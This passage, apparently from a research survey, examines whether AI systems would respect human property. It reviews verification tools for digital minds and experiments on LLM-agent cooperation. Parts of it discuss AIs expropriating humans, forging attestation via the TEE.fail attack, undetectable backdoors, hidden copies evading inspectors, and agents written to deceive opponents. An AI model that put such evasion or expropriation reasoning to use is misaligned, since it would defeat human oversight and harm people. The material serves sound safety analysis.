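Assadi's argument concerns humans who own things but do no useful work, as in the retirement that Hanson described, and it doesn't require AIs to buy anything from them. Assadi begins with Alaska, whose property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could change the constitution to take it, and would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. Some Americans would object because they care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main deterrent is that everyone else would wonder whether their property would be taken next. People who expect to lose their property have little reason to work or invest, so there would soon be less for anyone to buy.

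After taking power in Russia, the Bolsheviks seized most of the country's land and factories. In the interview with Filan, Assadi says that industrial output then fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. The seizures caused only part of that decline, because Russia was also fighting a civil war after years of world war. The Bolsheviks also took property from people whose work the economy needed. Taking property from people who no longer work might do much less damage.

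Filan objects that the productive AIs could take everything from those who produce nothing and still respect each other's property. Assadi replies by imagining three increasingly capable kinds of AI, A, B and C. A is useful now, but one day it will be obsolete and live on its savings. If the AIs have established that anyone useless may be robbed, A will then be in the same position as the humans, so it has a reason to defend them now.

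If upgrades could keep the A type useful forever, it would not have this fear. Assadi thinks upgrades might then keep humans useful too. Filan doubts this, because engineers can design AIs to be easy to upgrade, whereas nobody designed the human brain.

The most capable AIs might never expect to become obsolete. Assadi thinks they would still hesitate to rob humans if weaker AIs might respond by going on strike or demanding higher wages. Filan suggests that the stronger AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs might destroy the computers first. Human safety would then depend on how much damage the weaker AIs could do and whether they see an attack on humans as a threat to themselves.

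A second calculation shows when that fear is strong enough. Let G be what the AIs would gain by expropriating humans, L what they would lose if expropriation spread among them, and p the probability that it would spread. Expropriation pays when

G > p × L.

Suppose AIs would gain 10 units by acting against humans, but with probability p would also lose 60. The gain exceeds the expected loss whenever p is below 10/60, or one in six. If p is 30%, the expected loss is 18 units, so the AIs do better to leave humans alone. If p is 5%, the expected loss is 3 units, so they do better to act against them.

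On this reasoning, humans are safer when they own less. If they own 1 unit, taking it is worthwhile only if the probability is below one in 60, but if they own 30, it is worthwhile whenever the probability is below one half. AIs would therefore be most tempted if they became able to seize human property while humans still owned most of the world. Yudkowsky and Soares have this case in mind when they say that AIs would have to join in a "joint hallucination" in which humans control almost everything on Earth. AIs would be less tempted if humans gradually came to own a small part of a much larger economy.

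Verifiable commitments would lower p. If the AIs could read each other's code, they could agree to take from humans but never from one another, and each could check that the others would comply. Assadi's doubts about opaque networks and back doors apply here too, but the commitments wouldn't need to be perfect. In the example, they would only need to bring p below one in six.

A better reason to think the fear might persist is that an AI can inspect only minds that already exist, while the A type fears a more capable AI that nobody has built yet. A promise among today's AIs wouldn't restrain that future AI unless they also controlled what gets built, as a singleton might. With that control, they could protect their own retirement without protecting humans.

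Assadi accepts that property rights would give little protection against a single AI that outgrew everyone else, since such an AI would have no partners to frighten. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi gives a 5–10% chance to a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself so quickly that this might happen. Assadi guesses that the risk of human extinction or something similar is also around 5–10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

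Even if expropriating humans would be a mistake for every AI, one of them might do it. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5% chance of making this mistake, and that once one has started, the others will have less reason to hold back. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 AIs starts is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. Among 1,000 AIs, it is over 99%. Assadi shares this concern but suggests that the other AIs might police the offender to protect the system they all rely on. They might also tolerate a smaller theft, much as conquerors have often let the conquered keep part of their land.

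Policing works best if everyone agrees on what counts as an offence. Assadi calls secure property a focal point, a rule that people settle on because each expects the others to. Goldstein argues that humans and AIs may lack such shared rules in wartime. Human armies can agree to spare civilians or stop at a border because both sides have civilians and borders, but AIs may have neither. Goldstein suggests giving AIs their own territory and a part in democratic politics. Salib and Goldstein think political rights are probably unnecessary for peace. Votes for AIs would also bring back the problem of minds that win elections by copying themselves.

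Companies also need a reason to build AIs that can keep their own wages. Filan has suggested that such rights might amount to a pause in AI development. Assadi answers that companies could train AIs to hand over their pay willingly, or the law could reserve part of it for the developer. But if companies could reliably train AIs to give away their income, they could probably train them not to rob people, and human safety wouldn't depend on property rights. Assadi agrees, but expects AIs' values to drift over many generations and wants a system of property in place when they do.

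### Staying because it is convenient

AIs might also respect human property because working within the existing system is easier than leaving it. At first humans will own most of the factories, chips and power stations. An AI company that rents them can grow faster than one that builds its own outside the human economy, so AIs that keep to human law could outcompete those that don't. Similarly, American workers pay taxes to support retired people they have never met, mostly because becoming an outlaw or leaving the country would be worse.

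This gives AIs a reason to obey the law, provided that its burdens aren't too heavy. A 99% tax, for example, might drive them away. They have less reason to refrain from changing the law. Pensioners can vote to protect their payments, and governments depend on human taxpayers. A government that got nearly all its revenue from AI companies would have less need to please human voters. The companies could press it to cut payments to humans legally, and humans could then lose their income without any AI breaking a contract.

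### Buying protection for humans

So far the AIs have been indifferent to humans. A third calculation shows how little concern might be enough. Suppose 100 equal parties divide the world's resources, and one of them would spend 0.5% of its share on human safety. It owns 1% of the total, so it can offer

1% × 0.5% = 0.005% of everything.

If protecting humans would take 0.001% of everything from the others, this party can offer them five times what they would lose. But if protection meant giving humans 0.01% of everything, the share that Shulman and Bostrom considered, it would take twice what this party is willing to give up, and humans would need two such parties.

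Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, explains why trades like this can work. They imagine a millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. The millionaire could acquire most of them with a tiny part of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money. Similarly, a group that wanted a traditional human paradise might take the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to a group with different ideals, and each could get almost everything it wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill are writing about groups with different moral views, not specifically about humans and AIs. But human safety suits this kind of trade well, since humans need a small and specific part of the universe.

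The trade is harder if every party values each extra unit of resources as much as the last. A party that wants as many paperclips as possible would still trade away the Earth, but only for resources elsewhere that let it make more paperclips than it could with the Earth. The party that cares about humans would have to own those resources and be willing to give them up.

The number of parties also matters. If each has an independent 1% chance of caring about humans, the probability that at least one does is about 63% among 100 parties but under 10% among ten. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that concentrated power makes it less likely that the right values are represented at all, and that a majority might ban something that only a minority values. A world authority that decided by majority vote could therefore prevent a trade that would have protected humans, even if the majority would have lost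 nothing from it.

Caring about humans also makes a party vulnerable to threats. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. An indifferent AI could threaten humans in the same way. Suppose each of the other 99 parties could harm humans on its own, and each demanded 0.001% of everything in return for not doing so. Their demands would total 0.099%, about 20 times what the caring party is willing to give up. It could protect humans within that limit only if a single agreement bound all 99 parties.

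A party with readable code could commit never to give in to threats, which would remove the reason to threaten it. This works only if the threatener sees that commitment before committing to carry out the threat. A legal system might instead ban such threats, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that all parties would accept one, or that it would last. They also warn that threats could make the future worse even if only a small share of resources went into carrying them out.

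### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the dispute depends on how long humans will contribute something that AIs cannot easily make or take. Salib and Goldstein identify a good reason for AIs to keep the peace during that time. Their argument barely covers what happens afterwards, and neither side expects human labour to remain valuable forever.

Whether a peace would include humans depends a lot on who can join the commitments. If AIs can bind one another and decide what their successors will be like, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that they could keep a lasting peace without humans. If they can't, humans would have some protection, as Assadi argues, because the weaker AIs would have their own reasons to oppose expropriation. Humans might take part through AI representatives, but they would have to trust them to judge designs that humans couldn't judge themselves.

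If humans contribute nothing to an agreement among digital minds and cannot join it, they need at least one party with resources that cares what happens to them. Protecting humans could take few resources, but that party would need the agreement to stop all the others from harming humans or threatening to. Humans have the most to offer early on, while AIs still depend on them, but there may not yet be a way to verify that the AIs will keep the agreement.

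## What cryptography, hardware and inspection can verify about a digital mind

A party deciding whether to rely on a digital mind's promise could check four things, from easiest to hardest: which software is running, whether it ran correctly, whether its actions stay within agreed limits, and what the mind intends. Engineers have built tools for the first three, though many are prototypes that only their developers have tested. Researchers have only partial methods for checking intent.

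### Which software is running

Dai worried that an AI could display one program and run another. Remote attestation addresses this with a signed report from a chip:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and vouches for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. When a program loads, the chip computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes.
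3. The other party sends a fresh random number. The chip signs the hash together with this number, so nobody can reuse an old report.
4. The other party checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it expected.

The chip also keeps the program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which is meant to stop the computer's owner from reading or changing it. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents and ways to verify them, describes this as the approach industry has adopted most widely. The approach can handle large models, but everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

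They also have to trust whoever has physical access to the chip. The declared protections of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, exclude sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated such an attack, called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted output, and the researchers used these repeated patterns to recover secrets, including keys that sign attestation reports. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report that approved software is running. The attack worked on up-to-date Intel and AMD servers, and the researchers also used it to get around the protections on Nvidia's AI chips.

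Rival digital minds cannot assume that the other side won't do this, though a customer who rents a computer may reasonably assume it of the cloud company. The party under inspection would often own the building that houses the chips, so the two sides might need to keep the chips somewhere they both guard.

Even an accurate report identifies a program without explaining how it works. Identification is enough for CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, because matching hashes show that two programs are identical. A neural network's hash shows only that its weights are the same ones somebody examined earlier.

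The owner of the computer can also interfere without changing the software. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to authenticate an agent's outputs when its host is hostile. It can combine attestation with other evidence, such as notarized transcripts of the agent's exchanges with outside services. Notarized exchanges typically take less than three times as long as ordinary ones. The host cannot pass off its own messages as the agent's, but it can still delay or suppress the agent's messages, including a warning of a breach that a digital mind had promised to give humans.

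### Whether the software ran correctly

Cryptographic proofs can replace trust in the chip. A provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of model weights. It then runs the model and produces a proof that those weights gave a particular reply to a particular prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights. A proof that reveals nothing except that the claim is true is called a zero-knowledge proof.

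These proofs turn the steps of a computation into equations between polynomials, and the verifier tests the equations at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points. If the degree is 1,000 and the verifier chooses among about 2¹²⁴ values, a false equation passes the test with a probability of at most

1,000 / 2¹²⁴, which is less than 1 in 10³⁴.

The verifier can therefore catch an error almost anywhere in a huge computation without repeating it.

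Producing the proof is the slow part. Xia and colleagues note that the first system to handle a language model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes per run. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve and suggested that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented the other system and compared the two. The overhead figure for FlashProve comes from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), which is an independent proposal despite its name.

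| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400.7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| Proving time compared with running the model | about 71–93 times | 41–50 times |
| What one proof checks | by default, one token | a whole reply |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Hides the weights | yes | no |
| Size of a proof | about 19 MB | 106–477 MiB |

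The overheads aren't directly comparable, because FlashProve's is relative to the time the model takes to read a prompt on a different system. Sable proves a 4,096-token request in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, for about 6.4 cents. That is affordable for an occasional act such as signing a treaty. But a digital mind that proved everything it computed would need extra computing power equal to about 45 times what it already used, and rivals that proved nothing would quickly outgrow it. Proving one reply in a hundred would add about 45%, and one in ten thousand about 0.45%. But if the other parties picked one reply in ten thousand at random, they would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of checking the one that broke an agreement. It would make more sense to require proofs for particular kinds of decision, such as orders to an army.

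Both systems prove the output of an integer version of the model, because ordinary AI arithmetic gives slightly different results depending on the hardware and the order of operations. Sable's integer version of one model chooses the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Parties relying on these proofs would have to agree to run the integer version instead of the original.

Cheaper methods check only part of the computation. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals the values along a path through the network. Song's proposal checks random pieces of the original model's computation, with no integer version. If a fraction σ of the computation is false, the probability that k random checks find an error is

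1 − (1 − σ)^k.

If half of the computation is false, the probability that 105 checks all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, low enough to deter a cheat who can try 2⁶⁴ times. But at the default settings, the guarantee doesn't cover a provider that falsifies just under half of the computation or replaces just under half of the tokens. Customers who want to know whether they got the model they paid for may accept this gap. The method is a poor way to check whether a promise was kept, though, because a single altered output could break it.

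Xia and colleagues also describe a method that accepts a result without proof unless somebody recomputes it and challenges it within a set period. This works for models with 7 billion parameters on ordinary computers, but it delays every result and needs at least one honest challenger. Digital minds with opposing interests might provide such a challenger. Humans would need a challenger they trusted, or enough computing power to check the results themselves.

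Similar proofs could verify how a mind was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a proof system for training, tested on models of up to 13 billion parameters. For a 512-token challenge, proving the parts of the computation that the system covers took 16 to 131 seconds. The builders of a joint successor would have to prove a training run of trillions of tokens. A proof that software ran correctly also doesn't show whether its behaviour is good, since a treacherous mind can run exactly as its weights specify.

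### Whether its actions stay within agreed limits

Other parties can hold a digital mind to an agreement without understanding the mind, if they control what it can do. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes running an AI agent inside a program called the Airlock, which is the agent's only channel to the outside world. The agent can ask the Airlock to make a payment or send a document, but it must attach a mathematical proof that the action will not break the contract.

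In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family cannot inspect the agency's agent, which might favour hotels that pay it commission. The contract sets three conditions:

- Spending commitments, including fees, never exceed 2,000 euros.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, from an AI model and prompt that both sides choose when they sign.

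Before the work starts, both sides use remote attestation to check that the host is running the published Airlock software. The Airlock takes custody of the passport and holds the agency's 300-euro fee in escrow until the contract ends. The fee is separate from the travel budget.

Suppose the agent wants to book a hotel for 900 euros:

1. It sends the request with a proof, written in the proof language Lean.
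2. The Airlock works out for itself which statement the proof must establish.
3. A small checking program goes through the proof.
4. If the proof is correct, the Airlock makes the booking. Otherwise it does nothing and tells the agent why, so the agent can try again.

The statement in step 2 is roughly

for every state s that satisfies the contract and fits what the agent can see, and every state s′ that the action could lead to, s′ satisfies the contract.

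The proof covers facts hidden from the agent, every answer the booking service might give, and the time while the booking is in progress. For the budget, the proof is just arithmetic. If the total is 2,000 euros and the agent has committed 900 for each of the first two nights, a valid proof exists for a third booking capped at 200 euros, but not for one capped at 201. The agent can divide the budget between the nights as it likes, and it doesn't have to plan the whole trip in advance.

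The agent in the example tries to book a hotel that pays commission, but the hotel has no rating, so the Airlock rejects the proof. The agent asks for a rating, gets a 5, asks again, and gets the same recorded 5. Later an email tells it to send the passport to an unfamiliar address, and the Airlock rejects that request too. Both requests fail because the statements to be proved are false and so have no valid proof, not because the Airlock detects the agent's greed or the trick in the email.

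The Airlock releases the 300 euros once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. The family cannot veto the payment, so the contract binds them as well as the agent. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass without this proof, the Airlock refunds the family.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold from start to finish, whatever the agent requests. They also prove that the Airlock pays only if the goal has been met, and that it starts either payment or the closing procedure by the deadline. The theorems depend on seven assumptions, none of which is about the agent's character.

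| Assumption | How it might fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| The models of the tools include everything that could happen during an action | A rating changes in a way the model left out |
| The Airlock starts the contract properly and maintains it between requests | It waits too long and misses the refund deadline |
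| The Airlock runs as designed | Its host forges the attestation report and runs an altered version |
| The Airlock's records stay true | A hotel cancels a booking that the records show as confirmed |
| The contract captures what the parties want | The agent books three nights in three different cities |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | It has another internet connection |

An attack such as TEE.fail could break the fourth assumption, so the host should be someone both sides trust with the hardware. The sixth assumption is a problem even in the example, because the formal goal requires a hotel for each night but does not require the hotels to be near each other.

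The Airlock binds a party's actions without inspecting its mind, so humans can be parties too, with money or property in escrow. Humans don't need to judge how a digital mind works, which partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares's objection that humans could not tell a trustworthy design from a swindle. But they would have to judge the contract, and a cleverer party might propose clauses that look fair and mostly benefit itself. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that other AI agents could draft the clauses, explain them in plain language, and search for outcomes that satisfy the contract's wording but defeat its purpose, though humans would then depend on those agents.

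A contract of this kind could enforce some norms that protect humans. Suppose a city's water pumps accept commands only from an Airlock, and the Airlock accepts only commands that keep the supply above a set level. A digital mind could then run the pumps without being able to cut off the city's water. This safeguard would not require confining every digital mind, provided that none could reach the pumps another way or seize them by force.

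The method is better at preventing harm than at requiring help, because the theorems guarantee that certain things never happen but can't make an agent finish a job. A digital mind that promised to feed people could stop. The contract could require it to leave a deposit that passes to humans if it misses a deadline for proving delivery. This would work only if losing the deposit were worse for the digital mind than supplying the food, and if humans could still buy food with the deposit.

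Two digital minds could use the same mechanism to enforce an agreement to drive humans off their land, or to make a threat credible. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that contracts can harm outsiders, and suggest requiring extra approval or disclosure for some contracts. They developed the method for one agent under one contract. Nobody has yet measured how often agents can find the proofs in time, or what resources that would take in practice.

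### What it intends

A contract covers only the actions that its drafters thought to restrict. Others would need to know what a digital mind will try to do before giving it wider freedom. They might eventually be able to learn this through interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

Researchers can find patterns of activity in a neural network that correspond to particular concepts, and can change the model's behaviour by strengthening or suppressing them. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only converse with the model did not. But inspectors who find nothing may have missed something, and a digital mind might be much more capable than they are. Xia and colleagues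 observe that current proof systems cannot formally verify a large language model against a specification, as engineers can with a simple rule-based program.

A mind's builders might also deliberately give it a back door, a secret trigger that changes its behaviour. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a builder can add a back door to any classifier so that nobody can find it by testing the model. The altered model changes its answer when its input contains a valid digital signature, so finding a trigger without the secret key would mean forging a signature. They also proved that, for some simple networks, even someone with all the weights and training data cannot efficiently tell a model with a back door from a clean one.

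In 2024 other researchers built back doors into transformers, the type of network behind language models, that defenders could not trigger even with full access to the weights. The same year, Goldwasser and others showed that a defender can sometimes remove a back door without finding it, if the model's task has a simple enough mathematical form. Nobody knows how to do this for general intelligence. A mind with a back door can break its promises undetectably, and Duclaux and colleagues proved that reading code does not help in that case. An Airlock would still restrict such a mind, because triggering the back door doesn't make a false statement provable.

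Even perfect inspection of a mind would miss what it did beforehand. It could program a hidden machine to attack in a year's time, erase its own memory of doing so, and then sincerely promise peace. Leskelä makes a similar point in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* about an agent that redesigns itself to be easy to read. Others would still have to search the outside world for anything it changed before the redesign, which would take substantial resources.

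Another copy might also be running elsewhere. Song notes that a proof of computation shows the provider holds a valid record of a run, but not which machine produced it. An attestation report likewise covers only one chip. A digital mind could let inspectors examine a copy that keeps the agreement while a different version prepares to break it in an undeclared data centre. Inspecting more of the declared machines wouldn't reveal the other version. The inspectors would need an inventory of nearly every powerful chip, and would have to keep it complete as factories made more.

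### Letting others do the checking

Digital minds that cannot read one another could rely on a third party. Leskelä assesses several ways for AI systems to make credible commitments, based on whether each can be used for many kinds of promise, works across different AI designs, and is worth the resources it requires.

Simple automatic devices are easy to understand but inflexible. The Soviet Union, for example, is thought to have built a system that could launch nuclear weapons in response to sensor readings with little human involvement. False alarms in nuclear systems have nearly led to launches. Leskelä doubted that simple devices could represent most interesting contracts. Proof-carrying contracts partly overcome this limit, because the agent does the difficult reasoning and the device only checks it. A delegate with different goals from its owner can also make a commitment credible,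 but others still have to verify the delegate. Reputation encourages honesty while the parties expect to meet again, and is least reliable when one of them could win everything by cheating once.

The first of Leskelä's two main alternatives is an arbitrator that the parties build together. It has far more computing power than any of them and judges whether each intends to keep its commitments. If several equally capable parties watch the construction, none can easily bias the arbitrator.

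Such a system may need vast resources. Researchers cannot fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons, even though a human brain has about 86 billion. An arbitrator might therefore have to be enormously larger than the minds it judges, and even then infer their honesty partly from their history and small inconsistencies in their behaviour. It would also have to grow as they grew. Suppose ten parties would each gain 5 units of resources a year from reliable agreements. The arbitrator would benefit them overall only if it used less than 50 units a year. Leskelä suggests that they might need it only during an unstable early period, after which most valuable agreements would already be in place. Norms that protect humans would need checking for much longer if competition kept giving digital minds reasons to drop them.

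The other alternative is a chain of trust. Agent A might be able to verify B because they share many components, while B can verify C because they have a long history. A and C cannot verify each other but can make an agreement through B. This requires no giant arbitrator, and humans might join through an AI they had studied for years. But the links have to exist already, and any of them can fail. If every link is independently 95% reliable, a chain of three is about 86% reliable and a chain of ten about 60%. A dishonest intermediary could also deceive both sides.

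Intermediaries might also take a share of the gains in return for their help. The Myerson value is a formula from game theory for dividing the gains from cooperation when only some players can communicate directly. If A and C can make a deal worth 90 units, but only through B, the formula gives A, B and C 30 units each, even though B contributes nothing except vouching. Humans who reached an agreement through a single trusted AI could be in A's position.

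Verification under these arrangements usually requires both sides to take part, which favours cooperation over extortion because the target of a threat has no reason to help prove that the threat is real. Leskelä notes that simple automatic devices are an exception, because they can make destructive threats credible without the target's help.

### Which promises are feasible

Digital minds could make some narrow commitments with existing tools. They could run a published program on an attested chip, provided nobody who has access to the chip attacks it. They could prove that a cryptographically committed model produced a particular reply. They could also put money in the control of software that releases it when a condition a computer can check is met. Humans could take part in all three without understanding the minds involved.

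Broader commitments are plausible but need engineering that nobody has finished. Proofs that need less computation could let large digital minds verify more of their important decisions, and jointly guarded data centres could make attestation harder to forge. Airlocks might control payments first, and later power stations or weapons, if engineers can write contracts that cover what those systems do and close every route around the airlocks. A jointly built arbitrator is more speculative, because nobody knows how capable it would have to be.

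No known method can prove that a large neural network has no back door, that it will keep its word in situations nobody foresaw, or that no other copy is working against the agreement. A promise never to harm humans depends on all three. Parties could prohibit particular harms, such as cutting off a city's water, but a mind that wanted to get around the prohibitions could look for a harm that nobody had listed.

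## Experiments with language-model agents on cooperation, contracts and rule-breaking

Nobody can yet prove how a large neural network will behave, so researchers also put AI agents together and record what they do. The agents are language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of human text, and they follow written instructions to play games, trade or work in teams. Some experiments test whether agents can use the methods that theory recommends, such as readable code and binding contracts. Others test whether agents keep a rule after seeing another agent break it.

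### Agents that read each other's strategies

Program equilibrium needs players who can tell from a program's code what it will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave twelve models the code of 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. After the researchers removed comments and class names, which might reveal a strategy, the best model (OpenAI's o4-mini) was right 88% of the time, misjudging about 29 programs. It was right 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The programs came from a research library rather than from opponents with a reason to hide their strategies.

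The researchers then had agents write their own programs. Every agent ran on the same model, Kimi-K2, with one of three goals: to maximise its score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to do so using deception where that helped. In each of ten stages, each agent read the program its opponent had used in the previous stage and wrote a new one. The two programs then played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or of the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and lose two points when the other player takes a coin of their colour.

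Another model, GPT-4o, classified the results. The deceptive agents tried most often to exploit weaknesses in the opponent's last program, and only they regularly wrote feints, code designed mainly to mislead a reader. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences and sometimes copied the opponent's logic. But the deceptive agents didn't score much better than their opponents, and they exploited the cooperative agents only moderately.

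Programs that examined the opponent's code during play were most common in the first stage. Later programs relied more on the opponent's moves, and in the prisoner's dilemma agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner calculated what would happen if higher-scoring types of agent multiplied. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score took over from every starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive one were both stable, so the starting mix decided the outcome. Cooperation can therefore survive selection in one game and disappear in another, even when every player can read every program.

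In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), Lin, Zhu and colleagues also had language models rewrite programs in response to another player's code. The programs solved several coordination games and a foraging task, but players in those games gain by working together, so they have little reason to cheat.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament of human-written programs in which analysing opponents' code was so fragile that the top three finishers ignored it and played at random. In Glass's own experiment, each strategy is a short document in plain English instead of code. One player, the dictator, receives 60 units and either splits them equally or keeps them all, and the recipient has no say. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' documents and works out what the dictator's strategy requires. Each of nine strategies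 played against all nine, including a copy of itself, in both roles. Two other models judged the same 81 cases and agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and 78 of them.

Players in this game value an amount v at ln(1 + v). Sharing therefore costs the dictator

ln 61 − ln 31 ≈ 0.68

and gives the recipient ln 31 ≈ 3.43, so receiving one share makes up for giving five. The winner was Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it and earned 59.1 points. Always sharing earned 48.1 and never sharing earned 40.4.

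The strategies in second and third place differed in how they treated players who share with everyone. Cooperation Coalition does not share with these unconditional sharers, because their generosity helps defectors. Chivalry protects them by treating every player as that player would treat an unconditional sharer. Glass modelled what happens when successful strategies spread. Under strong selection, about 80% of 2,000 random starting mixes ended with Cooperation Coalition among the survivors and the unconditional sharers practically extinct. In the rest, Chivalry survived and the unconditional sharers kept about 17% of the population.

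Humans could end up in the position of these unconditional sharers. Whether the sharers survived depended mostly on which of the two norms was more common at the start. The other strategies cooperated among themselves in both outcomes, so their cooperation did not determine whether the sharers survived. Benevolence didn't protect the sharers either, since the protective outcome disappeared if about 11% of the people choosing strategies cared only about total welfare. Total welfare differs by only 0.3% between the two outcomes, so someone who counts only the total has almost no reason to prefer the one in which the sharers survive. These results hold for nine particular documents, in a game where no player can misrepresent its strategy.

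### Which institutions raised cooperation

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several institutions using the same models and games. Six models from four developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which individual gain conflicts with the common good. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, and recorded more than 50,000 decisions. They tested these institutions:

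- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and remember the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players change partners every round but see the new partner's recent record. A fuller version adds the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- Mediation: a mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following published rules that depend on who else has delegated.
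- Contracts: the players agree on payments to one another that depend on what each does.

For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design and the group voted. A good contract can be very simple. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. If a contract makes anyone who defects pay the other player 2, each player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

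The table shows the average payoff on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the result after simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

| Institution | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller records | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not calculated |
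| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 99.9% |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that each of these institutions can in theory support full cooperation, except the simpler form of reputation, for which they proved a weaker result. The differences therefore come largely from how well the models used the institutions. The models had the most trouble with reputation. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, and giving the models more information made things worse.

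The last column, which matters most for competitive erosion, shows that selection removed the more cooperative models when there was no institution. When there was one, selection removed the models that used it badly, and cooperation rose. So competition can favour a norm that benefits the participants once something makes it enforceable. But these games have no outsiders, so they don't show that selection would favour a norm that benefits anyone else.

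The software in these games also carried out every contract automatically, whereas real digital minds would have to arrange that themselves. Earlier research tested contracts between agents that learn by trial and error. Tewolde and colleagues cite 2024 work by Haupt and others in which some contract designs ruled out wasteful outcomes but divided the gains unequally.

Contracts did much worse in a more realistic setting. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market with 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent made one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two. The agents bartered, and could take the goods a partner offered without handing over their own. Over 200 rounds, Ng and Shen added 16 programmed cheats in three waves.

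| Institution added to free communication | Honest agents' total payoff | Change from communication alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 1,556 | +29% |
| Freedom to drop and choose trading partners | 1,352 | +12% |
| Automatic regulator | 1,288 | +7% |
| None | 1,209 | |
| Contracts | 1,130 | −7% |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 | −9% |
| Court for complaints | 852 | −30% |
| Paying to punish others | 685 | −43% |

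Agents in this market had to propose, sign and carry out a separate contract for each exchange. They completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk. They broke about 21% of the contracts that came due, despite a penalty worth twice the value of a traded unit. In *CoopEval*, by contrast, the group agreed on one contract for the whole game. Digital minds might therefore do better with a few general treaties than with a contract for every transaction.

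The market ran only once under each institution, so chance may explain some of the differences. When Ng and Shen replaced the programmed cheats with language-model saboteurs, the most damaging version reduced the honest agents' payoff by 13%, but an earlier version raised it by 14%. The agents did fairly well without any institution, probably because they met the same neighbours many times and remembered who had cheated them.

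### Who does the punishing

Paying to punish others ranked last in that market. Each agent benefits when someone else punishes a cheat, so each has a reason to leave the punishing to others. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with groups of seven agents over 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. It then decided how much to put into its group's common pool, which grew by 60% before the members divided it equally.

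Agents running on Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as the 18.3 people gave in an earlier experiment. Those running on o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, gave 5.4. Nearly all the Llama agents joined the group with sanctions, but they rewarded others far more often than they punished them, while the people had punished more than they rewarded.

Punishment seems to affect language models and people differently. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the option to punish raises human contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens but lowers language-model agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

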